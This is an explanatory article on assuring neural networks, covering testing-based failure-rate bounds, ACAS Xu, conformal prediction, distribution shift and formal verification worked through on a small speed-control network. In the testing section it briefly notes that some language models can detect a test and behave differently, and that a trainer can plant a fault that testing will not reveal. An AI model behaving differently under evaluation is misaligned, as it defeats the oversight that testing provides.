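# Ways of assuring neural networks, from testing after training to guarantees built into the architecture

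## Requirements, evidence and the range of methods

Neural network assurance means showing that a neural network does what people need and avoids what they cannot accept. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so nobody can check it by reading code. Good results on the examples also do not show how the network will behave on other inputs.

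Engineers can deal with this in several ways. They can test the finished network, or prove mathematically that it meets a stated condition. They can apply the condition earlier by adding a penalty to the loss, or by building it into the output layer or the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections that stays fixed while training changes the weights. They can also add a guard, a simpler component that checks or overrides the network's output during use. These methods differ in when they apply the requirement and in how strong a guarantee they give, and these two differences are easy to confuse.

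### Writing a requirement down

A requirement is any statement of what the network must or must not do, and it can be as loose as "slow down near obstacles". A specification is a requirement precise enough to check. For a neural network it usually has the form "for every input that meets condition P, the output meets condition Q". *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, calls P the precondition and Q the postcondition. Most of the difficulty is in checking every input that meets P. Inputs are typically real numbers, so there are infinitely many of them and no set of tests can cover them all.

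A safety requirement rules out dangerous outputs. In *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a network that advises unmanned aircraft must never give the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Under a robustness requirement, small changes to an input must not change the decision. For an image x with correct label y, every image x′ within a distance ε of x must also receive the label y, where the perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to each input value. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input increases, so that, for example, a longer distance to an obstacle never produces a lower speed. This requirement compares two runs of the network, so P describes a pair of inputs with x ≤ x′, and Q is the condition N(x) ≤ N(x′).

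Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* why a classifier can't be required to be robust everywhere. A chain of steps, each smaller than ε, connects any input to any other. If no step may change the label, every input gets the same label and the classifier is useless. Engineers therefore state robustness around a sample of inputs, and the guarantee does not cover the rest of the input space.

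Many tasks have no complete specification. Devanbu and colleagues give the example of detecting pedestrians in images, where a complete specification would have to account for distance, orientation, occlusion and the natural variety of human shapes and poses. Engineers use neural networks for such tasks because they cannot write the function down. They can write a partial specification, which is a condition that any correct network must meet, such as a maximum steering angle. However, a network that meets this condition may still perform the task badly.

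### A small network with one fault

Suppose that a vehicle sets its speed from its distance to the nearest obstacle. The input x is the distance, scaled to run from 0 (contact) to 1 (the edge of the sensor's range), and the output is the speed, also scaled. The network is

N(x) = 0.8x + 10·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.52) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.54).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU term is therefore zero until x passes a threshold, after which it contributes a constant slope. Since x is never negative, 0.8x equals 0.8·ReLU(x), so N is an ordinary network with one hidden layer of four units.

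The requirement is that the speed never exceeds the distance. As a specification, P is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and Q is N(x) ≤ x. Between thresholds the network is a straight line, so a reader can check it by hand:

| Range of x | N(x) | Is N(x) ≤ x? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 0.8x | Yes |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 10.8x − 5 | Only up to x = 5/9.8, about 0.5102 |
| 0.52 to 0.54 | 5.4 − 9.2x | Only from x = 5.4/10.2, about 0.5294 |
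| 0.54 to 1 | 0.8x | Yes |

The fault is a narrow spike in speed, which peaks at 0.616 when x = 0.52, about 18% above the limit. The requirement fails on a strip about 0.019 wide, just under 2% of the input range, and holds by a comfortable margin almost everywhere else. Monotonicity fails too, because the speed drops from 0.616 to 0.432 as the distance grows from 0.52 to 0.54.

The specification is only a partial one. A network that outputs zero for every x satisfies it perfectly, and the vehicle never moves.

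### ACAS Xu: a decision table inside small networks

Research on proofs about neural networks has relied heavily on one real system, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu), the member of the ACAS X family for unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part that handles horizontal manoeuvres. Seven quantities define an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of these values, a table scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or right (a turn of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

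The table's grid has 120 million points and 600 million scores, even after the designers thinned the original by a factor of 180. The original took hundreds of gigabytes, and the thinned table still takes more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues judged that a size under 120 megabytes would suit older certified aircraft computers. Even the latest variants of one flight management computer have only 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

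Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the scores and cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000. The early prototype that most later studies examine consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Together they occupy about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

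The networks only approximate the table. When Julian and colleagues trained with an ordinary squared-error loss, the network matched the table's turning advisories in 72–74% of the relevant states. A modified loss, which gave more weight to errors that could change the best advisory, raised this to 90–94%. In simulated encounters the network beat the table on most measures, which the researchers attributed to the network smoothing over the jumps between grid points. Still, if a regulator had approved the table, the network would be a different function from the one approved. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) raises this as a concern for safety-critical use and proposes a compression method without neural networks. Christensen and colleagues study "Safety Nets", which pair a network with a small table of corrections.

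ACAS Xu is a convenient but atypical test case. Its table gives the desired advisory at every grid point, which is close to a complete specification, and few other tasks have anything similar. Its networks are also tiny, with orders of magnitude fewer neurons than realistic models, as Devanbu and colleagues noted in 2020.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the network meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. The distinction in aviation is much the same. In the wording that Siemens quotes from DO-254, a standard for airborne electronic hardware, validation determines that the requirements are "the correct requirements and that they are complete", and verification evaluates an implementation "to determine that they have been met". However, "external validation" means judging a network by its behaviour on tests when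 no requirement was used in building it.

Verifying the small network means checking the table of four ranges above, which shows that the network fails. Validation would start from the vehicle. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a speed limit that rises in proportion to distance may be needlessly strict close to the obstacle and too generous far from it. No analysis of N can settle this, because the answer depends on brakes and road surfaces.

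The ACAS Xu networks show the same gap. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of them, but each property covers a single run of a network, constraining the advisory it gives for certain inputs. Avoiding a collision takes many runs, because the aircraft turns, its position relative to the other aircraft changes, and a network issues a new advisory a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of advisories and resulting motion. They started from states in which the two aircraft are dangerously close, less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether any legitimate starting position led there. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system, but still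 found encounters in which the original networks steer the aircraft into a collision. The proofs about single runs had not ruled this out because their specifications did not cover collisions that develop over a sequence of runs.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is a tool that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network meets the specification. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. A tool can have either quality without the other. For example, a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Answering "proved" every time would leave no case open, but the answers would be unreliable.

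Practical verifiers are designed to be sound, and many give up completeness for speed. As Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain, these tools compute an outer estimate of all the outputs the network could produce from inputs in P. If the whole estimate satisfies Q, so do the real outputs, and the property holds. If part of the estimate violates Q, the network may be at fault or the estimate may just be too loose, so the result is inconclusive. Incomplete methods can handle larger networks than complete ones.

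When a specification is false, the most useful result is a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. For the small network, x = 0.52 is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm this with a line of arithmetic, without trusting the tool that found it. A proof requires more trust, because an error in the verifier could invalidate it.

All of this concerns universal guarantees, which cover every input in P. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these from statistical guarantees, which attach a quantified margin of error to a claim where a mathematical proof is hard to achieve. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the small network meets the requirement with a probability of about 98.1%. At least 98% of inputs therefore comply, but a universal guarantee would be false.

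The statistical claim also depends on where the inputs come from. With the same network and specification, a vehicle that mostly follows a wall at about half its sensor range would encounter the faulty strip far more often than 2% of the time. If someone chooses inputs to cause a failure, an average over random inputs offers very little protection.

### The Assurances spectrum

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, August 2026) is a recent attempt to organise the methods. It grew out of Seminar 25452 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules and logical reasoning. The article compares such systems on the four dimensions that RAIL stands for, which are Reasoning, Assurances, Interfacing and Learning.

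The Assurances dimension runs from networks trained without any requirements, which can only be validated externally, to networks with requirements built into their architecture. Methods between these two ends treat requirements as soft or hard constraints. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss, but the network may still violate the requirement in use. Developers often turn a logical rule into a soft constraint by rewriting it in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true, so that training can gradually reduce the degree of violation. A hard constraint is one that the system cannot violate under stated assumptions. One example is a "shield layer", which assigns zero probability to any output that might break a rule.

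They treat proof after training as a separate addition. Their example is knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and the links between them. A network can learn to predict missing links, and lowering its loss makes plausible links more likely without guaranteeing any of them. If developers then check the predictions against the database's rules and delete any that break one, the constraints move from "relaxed" to "verified".

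Chiatti and colleagues concede that they offer "only a qualitative treatment" and that a practical tool would need operational criteria, formal definitions and concrete metrics. This limitation matters most in the middle of the spectrum, which includes both penalties that discourage violations and shield layers that exclude them.

They also make a larger claim, that neural systems have "inherent limitations" in the assurances they can offer and that symbolic approaches will therefore remain essential. Their evidence is *The Price of Meaning* by Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), which is about memory rather than requirements on networks. It studies systems that store items as points in a space, with related meanings close together, and retrieve them by similarity. For a defined class of such systems, *The Price of Meaning* proves that old items become irretrievable as competing ones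 accumulate, and that some false recall is unavoidable. The core of the second result is that if the features of a word the system never stored are a weighted average of the features of stored words, its retrieval score cannot fall below the lowest of theirs. Any threshold that accepts all the stored words therefore accepts the unstored word too.

One can generously read the theorem by Barman and colleagues as showing that one family of retrieval rules cannot meet the specification "accept every stored item, reject every lookalike". The theorem puts no general limit on what engineers can prove about a network or build into one, and Barman and colleagues exclude systems with an external symbolic verifier from it. A better argument for explicit requirements is that a low loss guarantees nothing about the next input.

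### Early is not the same as strong

Introducing a requirement earlier does not always give a stronger guarantee. Soft constraints are the clearest example. A penalty on speeds above x, applied while the small network was being trained, would discourage violations but not rule them out. A proof is attempted only after the weights are final, yet a successful one covers every x from 0 to 1.

| Method | When the requirement enters | What success establishes |
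|---|---|---|
| External validation | Not while the network is being built | Acceptable behaviour on the tests |
| Soft constraint | During training | A tendency to comply, with violations still possible |
| Post-training proof | After training | Compliance on every input in P, for one fixed set of weights |
| Hard constraint at the output | In the design of the output layer | Compliance of every output, given the stated assumptions |
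| Property by design | In the design of the architecture | Compliance for every setting of the weights |
| Guard | During use, in a separate component | Compliance of the combined system, if the guard itself is correct |

A property built into the architecture has the advantage of surviving retraining, because it does not depend on the weights. A proof applies to a single set of weights, so engineers must prove the property again after any retraining, and the attempt may fail. However, the built-in assurance still depends on the designers having chosen the right property. Chiatti and colleagues point out that when an architecture enforces a law of physics, such as the conservation of energy, the assurance weakens if the assumed law does not fit the system or if the model leaves out some of the physics.

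## Testing a network that was trained without requirements

Engineers can validate a network externally by running it on inputs, judging the outputs and estimating how often it fails. They don't need the weights, the training data or a mathematical description of the task.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

Engineers start with the test distribution, meaning which inputs they test and how often each kind appears. It should match the operational profile, which is the probability of meeting each input in use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the failure rate as the total probability, under this profile, of the inputs that the network gets wrong. A mistake on a common input therefore raises the failure rate more than a mistake on a rare one.

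Engineers also need a rule or a person to decide whether each output is acceptable. For the small vehicle network, the rule is N(x) ≤ x. For a pedestrian detector, the decision usually relies on people who have marked the pedestrians in each image. The number of tests, n, determines how low a failure rate the results can support.

Suppose that the true failure rate is p and that the tests are independent. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a run without failures is unlikely. Engineers choose a small probability δ, such as 0.05, and reject every value of p for which a clean run would be less likely than δ. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives

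p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

After n tests without a failure, testers can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the network's failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n). For large n this bound is close to ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence. The 95% means that a network with a failure rate above the bound would pass all n tests at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular network has a 95% probability of being acceptable.

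To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, engineers need 2,995 tests without a failure, which is often practical. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, they need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system, or 340 years each for a thousand copies. If one failure occurred, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

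### Very low failure rates

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote it as the limit on catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil transport aircraft. They explain that it is not excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 that one such failure will occur. They also point out that an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours before the next failure, this observer must therefore first see 10⁹ hours without one.

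Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. For a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, they calculated the average wait to see one failure. It is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the wait falls to 16 days. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, and testers also need time to judge each answer.

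Driving is the best-known case. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred vehicles about 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock expected injuries and ordinary crashes to be much easier to measure because they are far more frequent.

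Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven almost the first of these distances. Its vehicles had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but it has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would have led to only about three deaths over that distance.

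Independent researchers have confirmed the advantage for more frequent events. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Road testing can therefore give strong evidence about crashes while leaving the death rate uncertain.

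### Starting with evidence from elsewhere

These calculations treat the system as a black box and assume no prior knowledge of it. In practice, a company has reasons to think a vehicle is safe before it goes on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include that evidence without overstating it.

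Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before testing begins. Few people could justify one. In the conservative version, an assessor states only a target failure rate ε and a probability θ that the system meets it. Many prior distributions fit those two numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests. When no test fails, this worst case places probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above the claimed bound p. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is then at least

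θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The middle row of this table shows results from Zhao and colleagues and the corresponding figure from Kalra and Paddock. The other rows come from the same formulas. In the first row, the target is ten times stricter than the claim, and in the other rows it is a hundred times stricter.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No prior evidence | θ = 90% | θ = 10% |
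|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 tests | 2,995 tests | 830 tests | 5,700 tests |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 69 million miles | 476 million miles |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3.0 billion hours | 755 million hours | 5.2 billion hours |

Strong prior confidence cuts the testing needed to about a quarter. This helps a great deal in the first row, but 755 million hours is still far too much testing to carry out. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than ε, however many tests the system passes.

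Most of the dispute is about where θ comes from. If an assessor set it at 95%, the formula would give 95% confidence without any testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means because it contains no machine learning. Most of the confidence would then come from this subsystem, and the rest from tests of the network. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later post to a mailing list, one of the researchers concedes that "strong claims remain hard to prove" and depend heavily on the confidence people had beforehand.

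Prior confidence can also make a poor record harder to overcome. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet with 43 deaths and a claim of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's approach requires about 5 billion miles to support the claim, whereas the conservative method with θ = 90% requires 79 billion. That many deaths would be very unlikely if the vehicles met the much stricter target, so the record is strong evidence against the prior belief.

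### Random tests and directed search

The faulty strip in the small network covers about 1.92% of the input range. If engineers test 100 distances chosen uniformly at random, they miss the strip with probability (1 − 0.0192)¹⁰⁰, or about 14%. They then see no failures and can claim a failure rate of at most 3.0%. That claim is true, since the actual rate is 1.9%, but the network still contains the fault.

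Evenly spaced tests can do worse. A grid with spacing 0.05 has points at 0.50 and 0.55 but none between them, so it misses the strip however often the engineers repeat the test. Any spacing below 0.019 would be certain to catch the fault, but nobody knows the right spacing in advance. Fine grids also need many more points as the number of inputs grows. About 54 points are enough for one input, but the same spacing across the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network needs about 460 million.

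Adversarial search looks for failures deliberately, usually by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each input would change the output. For the small network, the search tries to increase the excess speed, N(x) − x, which is positive when the vehicle breaks the limit. Suppose it moves x by 0.01 at a time in whichever direction increases the excess. If it starts below 0.50, it moves down to 0, where there is no violation, but if it starts above 0.50, it moves into the faulty strip and finds the spike. A single random start succeeds about half the time, and ten starts all fail only about 0.1% of the time. Those ten searches take about 240 steps in total, and the same number of random tests would miss the fault about 1% of the time. The advantage is usually much larger with thousands of inputs, because the gradient gives a direction for all of them at once.

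An unsuccessful search proves very little, however, because all ten starts might lie below 0.50 and end at 0. The search also does not sample from the operational profile, so its results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

Coverage-guided testing adapts an idea from ordinary software, where engineers measure how much of the code their tests execute. For a neural network, a tool can measure the share of units that at least one test has activated, then alter the inputs to activate more. *Verification of the learned model*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, refers to several such tools, including DeepXplore, DeepGauge and TensorFuzz.

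In the small network, the single input x = 0.6 activates all four units, so coverage is complete even though the tests have not found the fault. Bensalem and colleagues object more generally that units lack the clear meaning that variables have in a program, so coverage may be unrelated to the property engineers care about. A stricter measure requires a test for every combination of active and inactive units. In the small network, this puts one test between 0.50 and 0.52 and another between 0.52 and 0.54, but if the tests are placed at random within these intervals, both still miss the fault about 27% of the time. An ACAS Xu network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

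Both kinds of search are valuable because a single counterexample proves that a property does not hold. In the workflow Bensalem and colleagues describe, engineers search for failures first and attempt a proof only if they find none. Neither kind protects much against sabotage, because someone who trains a network can plant a fault that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of testing will reveal.

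### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee for any network. It replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee is called distribution-free because it holds for any distribution of inputs, as long as that distribution stays the same.

Engineers set aside n labelled examples that they did not use in training. For each one they calculate a score that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct answer, for instance 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. They sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where α is the error rate they accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is q, the prediction set for a new input x is

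C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q},

which contains every answer y whose score s(x, y) is no worse than q. The guarantee is that the correct answer lies in C(x) with probability at least 1 − α.

If the new example comes from the same source as the others, the guarantee holds because its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. The new score has 100 equally likely places, and in 90 of them it is no larger than q. A poor network gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its prediction sets are larger and less useful.

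The probability is an average over all inputs. If a tenth of scenes contain snow, a detector can be wrong in every one of them and still meet a 90% guarantee if it is right in all the others.

The same calculation works on the small network if the score is the excess speed, N(x) − x. With a large set of uniformly random distances and α = 0.05, q is about −0.006. The next speed will then be at least about 0.006 below the limit with a probability of 95%, so the result doesn't reveal the fault. With α = 0.01, q rises to about 0.046, which puts the bound above the limit and makes the fault obvious.

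### When the assumptions fail

All of these statistical claims assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), lists causes such as changing weather, different camera setups in cars and different imaging protocols in hospitals. It adds that image classifiers often give high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data, so the network's confidence may not reveal the shift.

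If the vehicle that follows a wall at about half its sensor range always stays at distances between 0.45 and 0.55, its failure rate is 19%, even though 100 clean tests over the whole range supported a bound of 3%. Engineers can correct the bound if they know how much the input distribution might change. When no input is more than w times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate is at most w times the rate in testing. Here w is 10, so the corrected bound is 30%.

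Waymo's overall crash figures may not hold everywhere its cars drive. Clubic reports that IIHS researchers found the robotaxis crashed 68% less than human drivers overall, but 4% more in Austin. The article gives no margin of error, so chance may explain the gap, but the overall figure did not predict the result for that city. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* says Waymo's own comparison leaves out motorways and comes from places with practically no snow, so it gives little evidence about how the cars would perform on a snowy motorway.

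Evidence gathered before a change in operating conditions can still count in part afterwards. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a vehicle that passes from winter to summer, with an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

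The claims also assume that the network does not change, but developers keep changing real systems, often because testing or use has revealed a problem. In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its vehicles handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Miles driven before such a fix are evidence about the earlier version.

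Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles of testing a new version might need, starting with 69 million miles without a death for the old one. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no further testing is needed. At 99% certainty the new version needs 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. This is more than the original 69 million because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the old version but has only a comparison for the new one. Language models pose a different problem because some can detect a test and behave differently during it.

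A faulty judge can make the result wrong even when the inputs are right. If the judge detects only half of all failures, engineers must double the bound. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can interrupt a vehicle's planned action. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, nobody can observe whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their simulation. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log that records failures without their type, and so counts a needless stop the same as a missed hazard, can lead to "dangerously optimistic conclusions", even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

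Judging is also difficult on the road. Police reports miss some crashes between human drivers, so Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human injury figures. Without it, the reported reduction of 82% would shrink to roughly 75%, which is still large. Comparisons of death rates are more sensitive to such decisions. Federal records for the year to May 2026 include a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell and was then hit by another car. If an assessor counts this as a failure, the distance needed to match the human death rate rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, has warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

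The tests must be independent too. A monitor that makes ten decisions per second at one junction faces nearly the same situation each time, so 50,000 decisions may contain far less information than 50,000 independent tests. Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is "only approximate, at best" for such data.

Finally, engineers must not use the test set to choose or improve the network. A network that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 tests. If a team tries 20 such networks, each on its own tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the team may then present that one as proven. If the team fixes the number of candidates beforehand, it can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which only roughly doubles the number of tests required, from 299 to 597. Retraining on failed tests and then repeating them is worse, because the network may have learned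 only those cases, so the team then needs new tests.

### Large networks and informal requirements

The number of tests needed to support a given failure rate doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture. A network with four units and one with billions both need 2,995 tests without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, although each test of the larger one takes more computation. Engineers can test a complete vehicle in the same way as a single network. Random sampling can also support robustness claims about individual images, through a method called randomised smoothing.

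Testing also works for tasks without a complete specification, such as pedestrian detection, because people can usually tell when a detector has missed someone. Ashmore and colleagues recommend tests that reflect the conditions of use. For a car, they consider changes in weather more meaningful than changes in image contrast. A tester can photograph the same street in fog and ask people to mark the pedestrians, without having to express fog as a mathematical condition on the input.

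## Proving a property of a trained network

To prove a property of a trained network, engineers need its weights and a written specification. Verifiers use different mathematics, but nearly all search for a counterexample and report a proof once they have ruled out everywhere one could be.

### Turning the question into a search

The verifier first combines the network and the negated requirement into a single mathematical problem. In the notation of *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the problem is to determine whether any input x in a set X has an output Φ(x) in an unsafe set S.

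For the small vehicle network, the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 has N(x) > x. Subtracting x in the output layer turns the excess speed into the output of a slightly modified network:

E(x) = −0.2x + 10·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.52) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.54).

The requirement fails if E(x) is positive anywhere. Sums are easy to handle, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Each unit is either inactive, with output 0, or active, with an output equal to its input z. A solver can represent this choice exactly with a switch a that is 0 or 1. If z always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the constraints

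y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

leave ReLU(z) as the only possible value of y. This encoding is known as mixed-integer programming. Even an ACAS Xu network has far too many combinations of switches to try them all, so verifiers use cheaper calculations to rule most of them out.

### Bounding the outputs

Interval propagation is the simplest of these calculations. It gives every quantity in the network a lower and an upper bound and passes the bounds forward one layer at a time. For a layer z = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the new bounds are

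lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU then turns the bounds [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

For x in [0, 1], the three ReLU terms in E lie in [0, 0.50], [0, 0.48] and [0, 0.46]. The upper bound on E is therefore 0 + 10 × 0.50 − 0 + 10 × 0.46 = 9.6, a hundred times the true maximum of 0.096. The bound is this loose because interval propagation treats the four terms of E as independent, although they all depend on the same x. To reach 9.6, x would have to be 0 in the first term, 1 in the second and fourth, and at most 0.52 in the third.

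Linear relaxation keeps that information. It replaces each ReLU whose state is uncertain with two straight lines, one below it and one above:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The verifier works back from the output to the input, using the upper line where a weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. In the small network, the upper lines for the first and third ReLU terms are 0.50x and 0.46x, and the lower line for the second is α(x − 0.52). Substituting them gives

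E(x) ≤ −0.2x + 5x − 20α(x − 0.52) + 4.6x = (9.4 − 20α)x + 10.4α.

Every permitted α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the one that gives the tightest bound without risking a false proof. The bound over [0, 1] is 9.4 with α = 0 and falls to 4.888 with α = 0.47, where the terms in x cancel.

Another common method represents a set of values as a zonotope. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which applies zonotopes to language models, defines a zonotope as all points c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, where c is the centre, the g's are fixed directions, and each β lies between −1 and 1. Different units share the same β values, so the zonotope records which quantities rise and fall together. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds a direction to cover the error of its linear approximation. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021),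 verifiers sometimes remove directions to stay fast.

Suppose engineers repair the network by replacing the weights 10, −20 and 10 with 4, −8 and 4. The speed still has a bump at x = 0.52, but its peak is now 0.496, within the limit. The table gives the upper bounds on the excess speed for both networks over the whole input range.

| Method | Faulty network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 9.6 | 3.84 |
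| Zonotope | 4.992 | 1.997 |
| Linear relaxation with the best α | 4.888 | 1.893 |
| True maximum | 0.096 | 0 |

All the computed bounds are positive, so none of these methods can prove that the repaired network is safe or show that the other one is faulty.

### Splitting the problem

When a bound is too loose, the verifier divides the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. This is branch and bound:

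```
regions = {P}
while regions is not empty and time remains:
    remove a region R from regions
    search R for an input that violates Q
    if the search finds one: return COUNTEREXAMPLE
    compute an upper bound B on the violation over R
    if B > 0: split R in two and add both parts to regions
if regions is empty: return PROVED
return TIMEOUT
```

If B is zero or less, no input in R can violate the requirement, and the verifier discards the region.

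For the small network, cuts at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 are enough. Within each piece, every unit stays either active or inactive, so E is a straight line and reaches its maximum at one end.

| Range of x | Faulty network: E(x) | Maximum | Repaired network: E(x) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | −0.2x | 0 | −0.2x | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.52 | 9.8x − 5 | 0.096 | 3.8x − 2 | −0.024 |
| 0.52 to 0.54 | 5.4 − 10.2x | 0.096 | 2.16 − 4.2x | −0.024 |
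| 0.54 to 1 | −0.2x | −0.108 | −0.2x | −0.108 |

For the faulty network, the verifier finds the counterexample x = 0.52 in the second piece and stops. For the repaired network, no piece has a positive maximum, which proves that the requirement holds for every x from 0 to 1.

The table uses linear bounds, which, unlike interval bounds, become exact once every unit's state is fixed. On the last piece of the repaired network, where the true maximum is −0.108, interval bounds still give an upper bound of 3.57. A verifier that used only intervals would have to cut that piece many more times.

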